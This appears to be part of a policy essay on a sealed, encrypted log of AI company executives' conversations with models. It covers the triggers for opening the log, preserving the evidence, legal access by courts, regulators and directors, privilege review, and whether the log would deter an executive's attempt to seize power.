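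Unlike the other triggers, a court order may be able to compel an opening whatever the company's rules say. The list of triggers mainly limits what key holders may do without an order. Key holders could promise to contest any order that reaches beyond the alleged act, but only legislation could narrow what judges may demand. Courts also need a legal claim to act on. A search warrant requires probable cause, and a chief executive quietly gathering power may not have committed a crime yet.

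Directors know the company well, but they are often parties to the dispute, as they were when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. It would be safer to let them request an opening and leave the decision to the other key holders.

A gap in the log is an odd reason to open the seal, because the missing conversations aren't there to read and the entries on either side may reveal little. Investigators would probably learn more from the recorder's settings, which should show who changed them and when. Reading the settings also doesn't expose anyone's private questions.

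The company should not be the only judge of which incidents are serious enough to open the log. The scheme could use as triggers the safety incidents that California and New York require developers to report. To keep the log shut after such an incident, a company would then have to break the law by not reporting it.

Opening the log whenever an executive leaves would give anyone with something to hide another reason to stay in office. An executive who had seized power would presumably never leave. Departure should only delay the destruction of the keys by a year or so, in case former colleagues feel freer to talk. The keys should eventually be destroyed, and the passage of time alone should not open the log.

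### Preserving the evidence first

Cockpit voice recorders already work on an event trigger. They record pilots on every flight, but investigators normally want the recording only after an accident or serious incident. A crash is obvious immediately, but people may take a day to realise that a near miss was serious. By then the recording may have been overwritten, because US rules have long required only that recorders keep the last two hours.

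In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway instead of the runway at San Francisco and descended below 100 feet over other waiting aircraft. The crew's conversation might have explained the mistake, but the cockpit recorder overwrote it before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, counted 33 other events whose recordings were lost because people recognised the problem late or the aircraft kept flying (NTSB, 2024). Overwriting had hampered at least 14 more investigations since 2018, including one into an Alaska Airlines flight that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024.

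The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Congress has also required airlines to refit existing airliners by 2030.

A sealed log can hold years of entries, but evidence could still be lost if key holders destroyed a month's key on schedule just before somebody came forward. The scheme therefore needs a low threshold for pausing the destruction of keys and a much higher one for opening the log. A plausible, dated complaint should be enough for a pause, because a pause doesn't reveal anything in the log.

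After a minor incident, the pilots may be responsible for switching off the cockpit recorder on landing so that it doesn't erase the evidence. Preserving the evidence then depends on the goodwill of the people under investigation. An executive should have no part in the decision to preserve a log, and need not know about it.

Each pause in deletion should have an end date. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) cites US magistrate judge Stephen Smith's complaint that courts often forget about sealed surveillance orders, so temporary seals become permanent. A forgotten pause could likewise make a ten-year log permanent.

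### Opening a little at a time

The U.S. Code also bars the NTSB from publishing the audio of a cockpit recording. But the NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

A party to a lawsuit who wants more has to go through stages set out in another part of the U.S. Code:

1. The judge reads the unpublished transcript privately.
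2. The judge releases more of it only if the party could not otherwise have a fair trial.
3. If the transcript is still not enough, the judge listens to the recording privately and applies the same test.
4. A protective order limits whatever the judge releases to that case and to people who need it.

Key holders could treat an executive's log in much the same way. They could start with the times and model labels, which the custodian can see anyway, then open a few days of conversations, and widen the search only if they found a specific reason in those conversations.

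Even a limited release can give away more than intended. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reported that people had used AI to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio from a published image of the sound. The NTSB temporarily took down its public files on all crash investigations. Anyone publishing an account of an executive's log should be as careful with by-products such as a chart of when each conversation took place and how long it lasted.

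Some of the pilots' objections to longer recordings also apply to executives. Pilots told the FAA that crews might censor themselves and that investigators would hear earlier, unrelated flights. The agency answered that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. An executive can't expect similar protection, because the log exists partly to support penalties. The worry about exposing unrelated material is easier to address, since investigators could open only the entries around a named date.

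### When somebody has broken the seal

Under US wiretap law, investigators must take the recordings to the judge for sealing as soon as the wiretap order expires. The statute, as quoted in the federal appeals case *United States v. Diana*, lets the judge choose where to keep the recordings, requires that they be preserved for ten years, and allows investigators to work from copies. Prosecutors who cannot show an intact seal cannot use the recordings unless they give a satisfactory explanation.

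The U.S. Supreme Court considered this rule in *United States v. Ojeda Rios* (1990), a robbery case. Investigators had sealed two sets of tapes at least 82 and 118 days late, and the trial judge excluded both without deciding whether they were authentic. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to give an acceptable reason for the delay, even if they could prove that nobody had tampered with the tapes. It sent the case back because the supervising lawyer might reasonably have misread the law, but that excuse would count only if prosecutors had given it at the original hearing.

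The rule against late excuses could also apply to a sealed log. If the custodian noticed a gap, the company would have to explain it within a day or two and then keep to that explanation.

The penalty for a broken seal would have to differ from the wiretap rule, though. Excluding wiretap tapes punishes the government, which had the opportunity to alter them. At an AI company, the person with that opportunity may be the executive under suspicion, who would benefit if a broken seal made the log unusable. A gap in the log should therefore count against the company. US federal judges can already tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If key holders or investigators broke the seal, excluding the log would still make sense.

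### Corroborating a whistleblower

One employee's accusation should rarely be enough to open a chief executive's log, but people who know something may be afraid to be the first to speak. Laws against retaliation don't always protect them. Ayres and Unkovic mention that when officers reported misconduct, the Los Angeles police used to transfer them to posts far from home, a practice known as "freeway therapy".

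In an "allegation escrow", proposed mainly for sexual harassment, an agent holds each complaint in confidence and forwards it only if someone else complains about the same person. The second complainant doesn't know about the first, so investigators have less reason to suspect a copycat, although two people could still collude.

Suppose each employee who knows about a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it openly and a 30% chance of depositing a report in an escrow that opens only after two reports. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot is exposed depends heavily on how many employees know about it.

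| Employees who know | Chance of at least one open report | Chance of a match in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |

With these invented figures, the escrow does better only if at least three people know. Harassers often have several victims, with an average of 2.3 in one study of 92 arbitration cases that Ayres and Unkovic cite. A chief executive who uses a model to plan and tells no one may leave at most one human witness. The scheme should therefore accept other kinds of match, such as a payment record or an earlier flag from a monitor, provided the whistleblower didn't help create it. It should also let people who have deposited a report go public later, as Ayres and Unkovic recommend, so that a lone witness isn't left waiting for a match.

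It can be hard to tell whether two reports match. One employee might report that the chief executive asked a model how to flatter the directors, and a second might report that the request was about blackmail. Forwarding both reports could leave the second employee almost as exposed as if they had come forward alone. Ayres and Unkovic accept that whoever screens the reports will make some regrettable decisions. For an executive's log, it is probably better to err towards finding a match, because the key holders would still vote and the first opening would be small.

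### A claim about control of the board

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is fixing a fault on the evening of 3 March and sees part of a conversation in which the chief executive seems to be asking an unreleased model how to gain control of the board. Six days later, the engineer reports it to an independent lawyer. The trust that funds the scheme pays the lawyer to receive such claims. The lawyer asks the engineer what she saw and how she came to see it, then tells the key holders to keep their key shares for March.

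The chief executive, the general counsel and anyone else who reports to the chief executive take no part in what follows. The directors also have to stand aside, because some may be targets of the plan and others may gain from it. If a committee of directors holds one of the five shares, only four holders remain, and three must still agree. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three are available rises from 0.9% to about 5%, so the scheme should name a substitute in advance.

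Trying to replace directors is often lawful, so the written condition covers only plans to deceive or coerce them or to get around the company's voting rules.

The custodian checks the labels on the encrypted entries and confirms that the chief executive's account sent eleven requests to the unreleased model between nine and ten that evening. This fits the engineer's story, but anyone who knew the chief executive was working late could have guessed it. A week later, an assistant who doesn't know about the first report tells the lawyer that the chief executive had her draft a board meeting notice and leave out two directors. Three key holders then vote to open the log.

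The chief executive made about 40 entries each working day, or about 120 from 2 to 4 March. Of these, 18 involved the unreleased model. Those 18 are the first slice, about 0.2% of a year's entries. A filter team removes four that contain legal advice, and two outside reviewers read the other 14. Reading more would take another vote.

The key holders have not yet told the chief executive. Secrecy is less important here than in a wiretap case, since an executive cannot destroy a log that a custodian holds. But a chief executive who knew could still delete messages elsewhere, warn accomplices or punish the engineer. A drawback of secrecy, which Judge Smith observed, according to Frankle and colleagues, is that people who don't know about a surveillance order cannot contest it, and nobody else has much incentive to.

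A fair compromise would be to have an independent lawyer argue the chief executive's side before the vote, and to notify the chief executive within 30 days of the opening. Wiretap law normally allows up to 90 days for notice after an order ends, and a judge can postpone it further. The notice should give the condition that was met and the month, but not the hour, which could identify the witness because very few people could have seen the screen that evening.

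In this case the reviewers find nothing wrong. The chief executive had asked how founders at other companies lost control of their boards. Another entry shows that the two missing directors had withdrawn from the meeting because of a conflict of interest. The reviewers delete their decrypted copies and write to the chief executive that the entries did not meet the condition. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) similarly recommends that agencies conducting police surveillance clear people they find uninvolved and delete their personal information.

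The letter should not declare the chief executive innocent, because the important conversation may have taken place on another model. The encrypted entries should stay in the log until their normal expiry date, in case someone needs to check that the reviewers read them fairly. Nobody may use the engineer's report to reopen the entries for the same days without new evidence. She keeps her protection from retaliation unless she knowingly lied.

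### Counting openings in public

Outsiders will find it easier to trust the key holders if they can count the openings. Frankle and colleagues designed a way for outsiders to count secret surveillance orders. Each time a judge issues an order, the judge posts to a public ledger the date its seal expires and a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the order's content without revealing it. In a simple version, the judge hashes the order with a long random number, so that nobody can check a guess at the text. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the number, and anyone can confirm that they produce the posted hash.

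Police and technology companies also post commitments, along with mathematical proofs that each request for data matches an order. The courts can compute totals together without showing one another their own figures. These checks guard against abuse. A Brooklyn prosecutor, for example, was arrested in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

For logs of executives' model use, the key holders could refuse to use their shares until a request to open the log is on the ledger. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) calls this "transparent decryption". Opening the log secretly would then require three dishonest holders.

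The United States has about 900 federal judges, so one more sealed order usually reveals little to the public, though Frankle and colleagues concede that in a low-crime area it might warn a criminal organisation. At a company with twenty executives, a new posting would alarm anyone with something to hide. The key holders could instead post a commitment every day, usually to the words "no request", and publish the contents a year later. Until then, the postings wouldn't show which days had an opening.

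*Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network whose operators can identify users in exceptional cases, also delays disclosure. Its ledger eventually shows every request to identify someone, the reasons given and which requests succeeded, but never the person's identity. A scheme for executives' logs should likewise record refusals, since a series of rejected requests from the same director or agency would suggest searching without specific grounds. Several AI companies could also publish a combined total, so that a single opening did not reveal which company was involved.

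If everyone involved in opening a sealed log agrees not to record it, no one can detect the opening from the ledger. Frankle and colleagues face the same problem when police and a company collude, and they rely on trial judges to check for the proper entries before accepting evidence. Courts and boards could likewise check that the ledger records the opening before they accept evidence from a sealed log.

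### Emergencies

The process in the board case takes more than a week, which is too slow if a chief executive is about to have AI agents disable the company's security. Letting any two key holders open the log in an emergency would be quicker but much less safe. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two of the five are corrupt is about 2.3%, compared with 0.12% for at least three. Anyone who wanted to misuse the log would also have a reason to declare an emergency.

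It would be better to keep the threshold at three and speed up everything else. The holders could take turns on call, vote remotely, and act on one strong piece of evidence, but open only the last 72 hours of the log. US wiretap law offers a model for the review afterwards. In certain emergencies, investigators may start listening without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats the interception as illegal. Similarly, a separate panel could review an emergency opening within 48 hours and, if it disagreed, order the reviewers to delete everything they had decrypted.

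Suspending the executive's access to powerful models may be more urgent than reading the log. It would do more to stop a plot in progress and would reveal no private conversations. The scheme could allow a short suspension on weaker evidence than it requires for opening the log.

### How people might abuse the triggers

Executives could make a log useless by choosing triggers that almost never occur, such as a final conviction for treason, or by keeping the power to decide what counts as a serious incident. They could also start with good triggers and weaken them after doing something they regretted. To prevent such weakening, the server could add a hash of the current rules to the log every day, and the key holders could agree to judge each entry by the rules in force when it was recorded, so that a change would affect only later entries. This would also protect executives, because a new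 board couldn't expose old conversations under broader rules than the executives had accepted.

Rivals, directors and governments may be tempted to open the seal without good reason. A director who was losing an argument could allege a plot in order to see the chief executive's strategy, and officials who disliked a company could ask for everything its leaders had said about them. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes earlier proposals for government access to encrypted data that required a lot of computing power to recover each key, in the hope of preventing mass surveillance. That requirement would hardly deter a government that wanted one person's log. It would help more to require every request to specify an act and a date, and to have the key holders confirm any court order directly with the court, in case it is forged.

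Penalties for improper openings should apply to organisations as well as individuals. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) allows the agency to discipline employees who release recordings early or without permission. Wiretap law allows prison terms of up to five years for illegal interception or disclosure, and lets victims sue. A private scheme can't create crimes, but its contracts could require a key holder that breaks the rules to give up its role and pay the executive a large fixed sum.

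Deciding what to do with the evidence is harder. Suppose a rival bribes three key holders and the custodian to open a log, and finds a real plan to seize power. Excluding the evidence altogether would protect the plotter, but accepting it freely would reward the rival for the bribery. The scheme could bar the rival from using the evidence in a lawsuit or boardroom vote, and let the courts decide whether prosecutors can use it.

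## Who may read an opened record, and how much of it?

A private seal does not bind a court, and key holders who defy a judge's order to unlock entries risk a ruling of contempt.

OpenAI's copyright dispute with the New York Times and other news organisations illustrates how far such an order can reach. The plaintiffs sought users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered to run a search itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In her view, OpenAI had not shown how users'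 privacy was at risk, given those removals and a protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported.

An executive would have less protection than those users, because removing names does little when everyone in the case knows whose log it is. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs and parts of the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A journal is probably the closest thing most executives have had to a log of what they ask a model.

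### Who can demand a log today

Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena, which gives the recipient notice and time to object, or a search warrant, which lets agents arrive unannounced. They can also use both at once. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a contractor suspected of leaking classified information searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, laptops and other devices. Prosecutors subpoenaed the newspaper for much of the same material at about that time, according to a February *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. To read a sealed log, prosecutors would have to serve the custodian and enough of the key holders to unlock it.

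The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has its own version of a subpoena, the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, information and testimony (New Hampshire Banking Department, *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*). On 14 October 2026 it sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations too, so a custodian or key holder might well receive one. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If a chief executive had asked a model how to describe a security incident to customers,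 that conversation could easily be relevant to such an investigation.

If a company ignores a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. In June its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he would do so if he lacked the evidence to sue, but that if he already had enough, he might sue the company instead.

Parties to a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents in each other's possession, custody or control. Judges disagree about whether a company controls documents that it could obtain in practice but has no legal right to. An AI company that had given away its keys might argue that it could not produce the log, but its opponent could subpoena the custodian and the key holders.

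Members of the public can sometimes obtain officials' chatbot conversations from government bodies. In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received a request for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. DSIT withheld the history, according to its *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that DSIT's stated reason was that some of the prompts were personal. The magazine New Scientist then asked only for what Kyle had typed in his official capacity, and received it a month later. In DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), Kyle asks which podcasts would reach a wide audience, why small businesses are slow to adopt AI, and what antimatter is.

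The UK information regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, treats prompts that public servants write for work as official information and tells authorities to search any AI tool that keeps them. These rules do not cover a private AI company, but they could cover a public body that received decrypted entries from one. The risk of disclosure varies by agency. The FTC, for example, must generally keep confidential what it obtains through its demands. A sensible precaution would be to let regulators read entries at the key holders' office and take away only those they need.

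### Does the log create evidence that would not otherwise exist?

These demands, like the Krafton case, give a company's lawyers a reason to keep fewer records. US law generally requires a company to preserve documents only once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. A sealed log would preserve thousands of exchanges a year that the company could otherwise lawfully delete, and its opponents in any commercial dispute would know where to find them.

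The log exists to create this evidence in cases of serious wrongdoing. An honest executive might also need it to refute a false accusation. But it can do harm in an ordinary dispute, where a careless question about a supplier could become an exhibit at trial. Most of the executives harmed this way will have done nothing wrong.

Deleting messages can also count against the people who sent them. When Magistrate Judge William Porter approved the search of Natanson's home, he based his finding of probable cause on three main allegations. One was that she and the contractor had set their messages to delete automatically after a day.

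Destroying keys on schedule and contesting broad orders would reduce the log's drawbacks for the company without defeating its purpose. Legislators could also protect the log in ordinary commercial cases, much as Congress has protected cockpit recordings. Until they do, the company has to accept that some entries may be disclosed in disputes unrelated to seizing power.

### What directors may see

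OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors a much stronger right to information than outsiders have. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman v. Friedman*, called that right "essentially unfettered" and held that it extends to the company's legal advice.

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. In March 2013 his fellow directors were working on a deal to transfer a Miami hotel and other assets to firms that one of them controlled. When Kalisman asked for information, he was told that nothing was in the works. He learned of the deal on a Friday, and the board approved it the next day over his objection. He sued, and the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him. Laster ruled that all directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so the majority could not choose which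 directors saw the advice.

He recognised three exceptions:

- the director agreed in advance to receive less
- the board openly set up a special committee without that director, and the committee has its own lawyers
- the director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director could not reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers

In Kalisman's case the last exception applied only from the day of the vote, because the other directors had concealed their plans until then. Laster also held that a company cannot withhold information from a director merely because it fears misuse, though concrete evidence of misuse might change the result.

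Managers have even less power to withhold information from directors. In October 2019 WeWork's board formed a committee of two directors to negotiate with SoftBank, its main backer. SoftBank later abandoned a plan to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork's shares, and the committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name. WeWork's managers, led by a chief executive whom SoftBank had chosen, then recommended appointing new directors to decide whether the committee had the authority to sue. The board appointed two for two months, paid them $250,000 each, and they concluded that the committee did not have that authority.

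The committee wanted to see the managers' communications with the company's lawyers about this process. Bouchard (2020), in *In re WeWork Litigation*, ruled that managers cannot withhold the company's privileged information from directors on their own authority, because they answer to the board. He ordered WeWork to produce the communications and to make its chief executive available for questioning under oath.

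In another ruling that December, Bouchard held that SoftBank could not claim privilege over emails that two people had sent about its business from their Sprint accounts. The two also worked at Sprint, a telephone company, and its policies gave them no reason to expect privacy. If an AI executive used their company's logged systems to seek legal advice for another business, that business might likewise lose its privilege.

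Directors' inspection rights could undermine the triggers. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets directors inspect corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company must prove a purpose improper. A court might well treat the chief executive's log as a corporate record, and any director could then ask to read it without a trigger. Some shareholders could also learn what it contains, because a shareholder who places a representative on the board is generally entitled to whatever information that representative receives. At an AI company, that shareholder might be an investor with competing products.

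The best protection is probably an agreement, signed by every director on joining the board, to seek access only through the scheme. They need to sign it early because, as McCarter & English's *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients* advises, an exception must typically be in place before the privileged material exists. Laster left open how far directors can sign away access to information they need to do their job, so an agreement that sets a procedure for access is more likely to be enforceable than one that forbids it.

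### When the executive sits on the board, or controls it

Chief executives usually sit on their own boards. A chief executive under investigation could therefore demand, as a director, to see which entries the investigators had opened, what the witness had told them, and what the company's lawyers had advised.

A special committee with its own lawyers can keep this material from an excluded director, but that director has to know the committee exists. Forming one during a secret investigation would warn the executive. The board should set up a standing committee when the scheme begins, so that its existence doesn't reveal an investigation.

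Courts will protect such a committee even from people who control the company. In a 2018 dispute at CBS, directors tied to the controlling shareholder could not obtain a special committee's privileged communications. The court relied on the same three exceptions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Information Rights of Conflicted Directors*. But a controller can often replace the committee's members or, as happened at WeWork, find new directors to question its authority. Directors' rights are useful only while an independent director remains on the board to assert them. The key holders' contract should therefore let an opening continue even if the board dissolves the committee that asked for it.

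### What shareholders lost in 2025

Shareholders in a Delaware company can inspect some of its records before deciding whether to sue, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating possible mismanagement. They often used to ask for emails and texts as well as formal documents. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) presents the companies' view that these demands had come to resemble full litigation and could take months to resolve.

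In March 2025 Delaware amended section 220 to define "books and records" as nine kinds of document, including the bylaws, minutes of board meetings, annual financial statements, and materials directors received in connection with a decision. A chief executive's conversations with a model are not on the list. To get anything else, a shareholder must usually show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that specific records are necessary and essential to the purpose of the inspection. Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) point out that emails and texts now fall under this stricter test.

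A sealed log makes the test even harder to meet, since the shareholder would have to show that particular entries are essential without having read any of them. One shareholder, Robert Moran, met the test in December 2025, when Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, granted him nearly all the records he wanted from an events company he had once run. But the company had failed to defend the case, so the court accepted his factual allegations as true.

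Under the list of nine, log entries may still become board materials that shareholders can inspect if investigators attach them to a report and the board acts on it. The company could claim privilege and redact anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose, but it would be safer to give the board only the few entries it needs. The amendments also don't change ordinary discovery, so a shareholder who has already sued can ask for the log like any other litigant.

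### Limiting the search by date and subject

The Natanson search shows why a narrow warrant may not be enough. Porter rejected the prosecutors' first two proposals and spent about five hours discussing further versions with them. He then approved a warrant limited to records from 1 October 2025 onwards that came from the contractor or related to him. But the agents took whole devices, which held Natanson's drafts, her notes and her exchanges with about 1,200 confidential sources. The government acknowledged that it had probable cause for only a small fraction of what it seized.

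Key holders can limit a disclosure by account and date, for example by unlocking three days of one account and leaving the rest encrypted. Limiting it by subject is harder while the entries are encrypted, though a monitor running in secure hardware could find some of the relevant ones.

Reviewers may still come across evidence of something they weren't looking for. In a US criminal search, agents who lawfully find evidence of a different crime can generally use it under the plain-view doctrine. Porter asked the government whether it would give up that right if he let it review Natanson's files, and it refused. Before unlocking anything, key holders could require private investigators to agree not to use such evidence, with an exception for threats to life, but they could not impose that condition on a prosecutor with a warrant.

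### Filter teams and special masters

In a criminal case, the filter team usually consists of government lawyers and agents who have no other part in the investigation. *The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* (Fox, Schrantz and colleagues, 2022) describes creating such a team, with a magistrate judge's approval, as routine.

The leading criticism comes from a 2019 decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a search of a Baltimore law firm. Fewer than 1% of the seized records were relevant to the warrant, so the filter team would have read tens of thousands of privileged messages about other matters. The court held that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, and that the magistrate should have heard from the firm before approving the team. It also doubted the public would believe that government agents could ignore what they had read. Another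 worry, quoted in emptywheel's *Judge Nachmanoff Punts on Privilege* (2025), was that the team's mistakes would send privileged material to the prosecutors.

Porter followed that decision in February 2026 and chose to review Natanson's files himself. He compared letting the government's filter team read them to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse, because the government had been campaigning to find reporters' sources.

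The government replied that its specialists could recognise classified passages that a judge might miss and return by mistake. It also argued that a judge who searched evidence would become part of the investigation, and that the review would be impractical. Judge Anthony Trenga rejected these arguments in May, in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He noted that Porter had played no part in the seizure and that courts often review large amounts of classified material. He added that Porter could get help from both sides, including confidential search terms from the government.

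Prosecutors gave a different defence in their 2025 case against James Comey, the former FBI director, arguing that a filter team is less objectionable if the privilege holder knows about it from the start and can take disputes to the court. According to an order published by FindLaw, the court went further by letting Comey's lawyers see the material first and barring the government from reading any of it until the court had settled the privilege disputes.

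Most of these criticisms are about reviewers who work for one side, so the reviewers of an executive's log should answer to neither the company nor the investigators. If a court has ordered the opening, it can appoint a special master, usually an experienced lawyer or retired judge, to review the material on its behalf. Without a court case, the key holders can hire somebody similar under a contract agreed when the scheme begins. Cost and delay should matter less than in a large criminal search, because one person could read 18 entries in an afternoon.

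Letting the executive's lawyers see everything first, as in Comey's case, would be fair but might let the executive warn accomplices. The reviewer could instead set aside anything that might be privileged and let the investigators start on the rest. A lawyer for whoever holds the privilege would then have perhaps five working days to claim it. If the privilege belongs to the company, that lawyer must not report to the chief executive. A judge would read any disputed entries privately.

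### When the legal advice is part of the plan

Privilege does not protect communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, but investigators may have to read a conversation to prove that this exception applies.

In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), tax investigators looking into L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, wanted tapes that a court clerk was holding under seal from an earlier lawsuit. The Church of Scientology claimed privilege. The US Supreme Court held that a judge may listen to such tapes privately, but only if the investigators first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the tapes might reveal a crime or fraud. The investigators may use any lawfully obtained evidence that no court has found to be privileged. Even then, the judge may decline to listen, after considering how much material there is and how much it matters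 to the case.

Suppose a chief executive, at the general counsel's suggestion, asked the company's model to write a false explanation for leaving two directors out of a meeting, and the reviewer set the entry aside as possibly privileged. Investigators could show a judge the meeting notice, an assistant's account of how the notice came about, and unprivileged entries from the same evening. If the judge found this evidence sufficient, the reviewer would give the disputed entry to the judge alone.

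The exception would not cover every dangerous plan. Legal advice on a lawful way to entrench a founder's voting power would stay privileged, however alarming it was. Reviewers should also let a judge decide whether the exception applies, so disputed entries will have to stay closed until somebody brings a court case.

### Releasing a single entry

A court will often need only one or two entries. The key holders can release only those entries, each with its key and an inclusion proof that lets the recipient confirm the entry belongs to the log. US courts already have a way to handle this sort of proof. Since 2017, US evidence rules have allowed a qualified person to certify a copy of digital data by comparing hashes, usually without testifying.

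Redaction makes it harder to prove that a record is unaltered, because replacing an engineer's name with a letter changes the hash. The server could avoid this by encrypting each part of an entry, such as the request, the answer and any attachment, with a separate key. The recipient would get the whole encrypted entry, which would still match its hash, but keys only for the parts they may read. To hide a name within a sentence, a judge or special master could check the full text and certify a redacted copy for everyone else.

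With some common encryption methods, whoever encrypts the data can prepare it so that one key reveals one text and a second key reveals another. In 2018 researchers showed that someone could use this to send an abusive image on Facebook and prevent the recipient from reporting it. The company's server encrypts the log, so the scheme needs a method that prevents a record from decrypting to different texts under different keys.

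An authentic entry can mislead when read alone. A request for a speech announcing that the chief executive has dissolved the board looks much less sinister if the previous entry shows that the speech was for a training exercise. When one side in a case introduces part of a statement, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the other side require any other part that in fairness belongs with it. Executives should likewise be able to ask the key holders to open further entries in their defence.

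Some of the limits in this table already exist in US law, and the scheme's contracts would have to supply the rest.

| Reader | What they may see | What they must show | Duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | The reviewers' findings and the few entries that support them | Membership of the standing committee, and a trigger that the key holders have confirmed | Duties to the company, and a promise not to tell the executive or the shareholders who appointed them |
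| Outside investigator | Unprivileged entries within set dates and on a set subject | A vote of the key holders or a court order | A contract that forbids other uses and requires the deletion of copies |
| Regulator | Unprivileged entries about the suspected breach | A formal demand within its legal powers, which the company can challenge | The agency's confidentiality rules, subject to any freedom-of-information law |
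| Prosecutor | Entries covered by the warrant or subpoena, after an independent privilege review | Probable cause for a warrant, or relevance for a subpoena | Grand jury secrecy, until the evidence is used in court |
| Court | Whatever it needs to decide the case, including disputed entries in private | Relevance, plus the *Zolin* showing for a private reading under the crime-fraud exception | Sealed filings and protective orders, though trials are normally public |
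| Public | The number of openings, and redacted entries that a court has made public | Nothing for the count, and a court's decision for the entries | None |

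## Would the log deter a seizure of power, and could executives end the scheme?

The log will deter an executive from seizing power only if the executive expects someone to read the evidence and act on it in time. For that to happen, the company's servers must record the relevant use, a trigger must fire, and investigators must be able to decrypt the entries and work out what they mean. Someone with the power to stop the executive must then do so in time.

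The table gives invented figures for two kinds of plan. In one, an executive gradually misuses a model over a year or two. In the other, the executive prepares carefully and acts within days. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all five gives the chance that the log stops the plan.

| Step | Gradual abuse | Fast, prepared attempt |
|---|---|---|
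| The servers record the use | 90% | 50% |
| A trigger fires | 50% | 20% |
| The entries are legible | 90% | 60% |
| Someone acts | 70% | 50% |
| There is still time | 80% | 10% |
| The log stops the plan | 23% | 0.3% |

The total cannot exceed the lowest figure in the column. Against the fast attempt, a recorder that missed nothing would raise the total only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and making the first four steps certain would raise it only to 10%. Against gradual abuse, improving the recorder from 90% to 99% raises the total to 25%, while improving the triggers from 50% to 75% raises it to 34%. Most research on tamper-evident logs is about protecting the record, but the triggers and the speed of the response probably need more work.

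### Why punishment after success deters little

Davidson, who led Forethought's report on coups, drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The book argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. The plotters might capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Officers who dislike the new rulers go along because they think everyone else has. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough.

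After a seizure of power succeeds, key holders who open the log are defying whoever controls the police and the courts. A plotter who expects to win therefore has little reason to fear the evidence. Suppose a failed plotter has a 50% chance of conviction without the log and a 100% chance with it. If the plot has a 20% chance of success, the log raises the plotter's risk of punishment from 40% to 80%. If it has a 95% chance of success, the log raises the risk from 2.5% to 5%, which is unlikely to deter someone who expects to end up running a country.

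The log can deter a confident plotter only if it makes success less likely. It would cut a 95% chance of success to about 73% under the figures for gradual abuse, but would hardly change that chance under the figures for the fast attempt.

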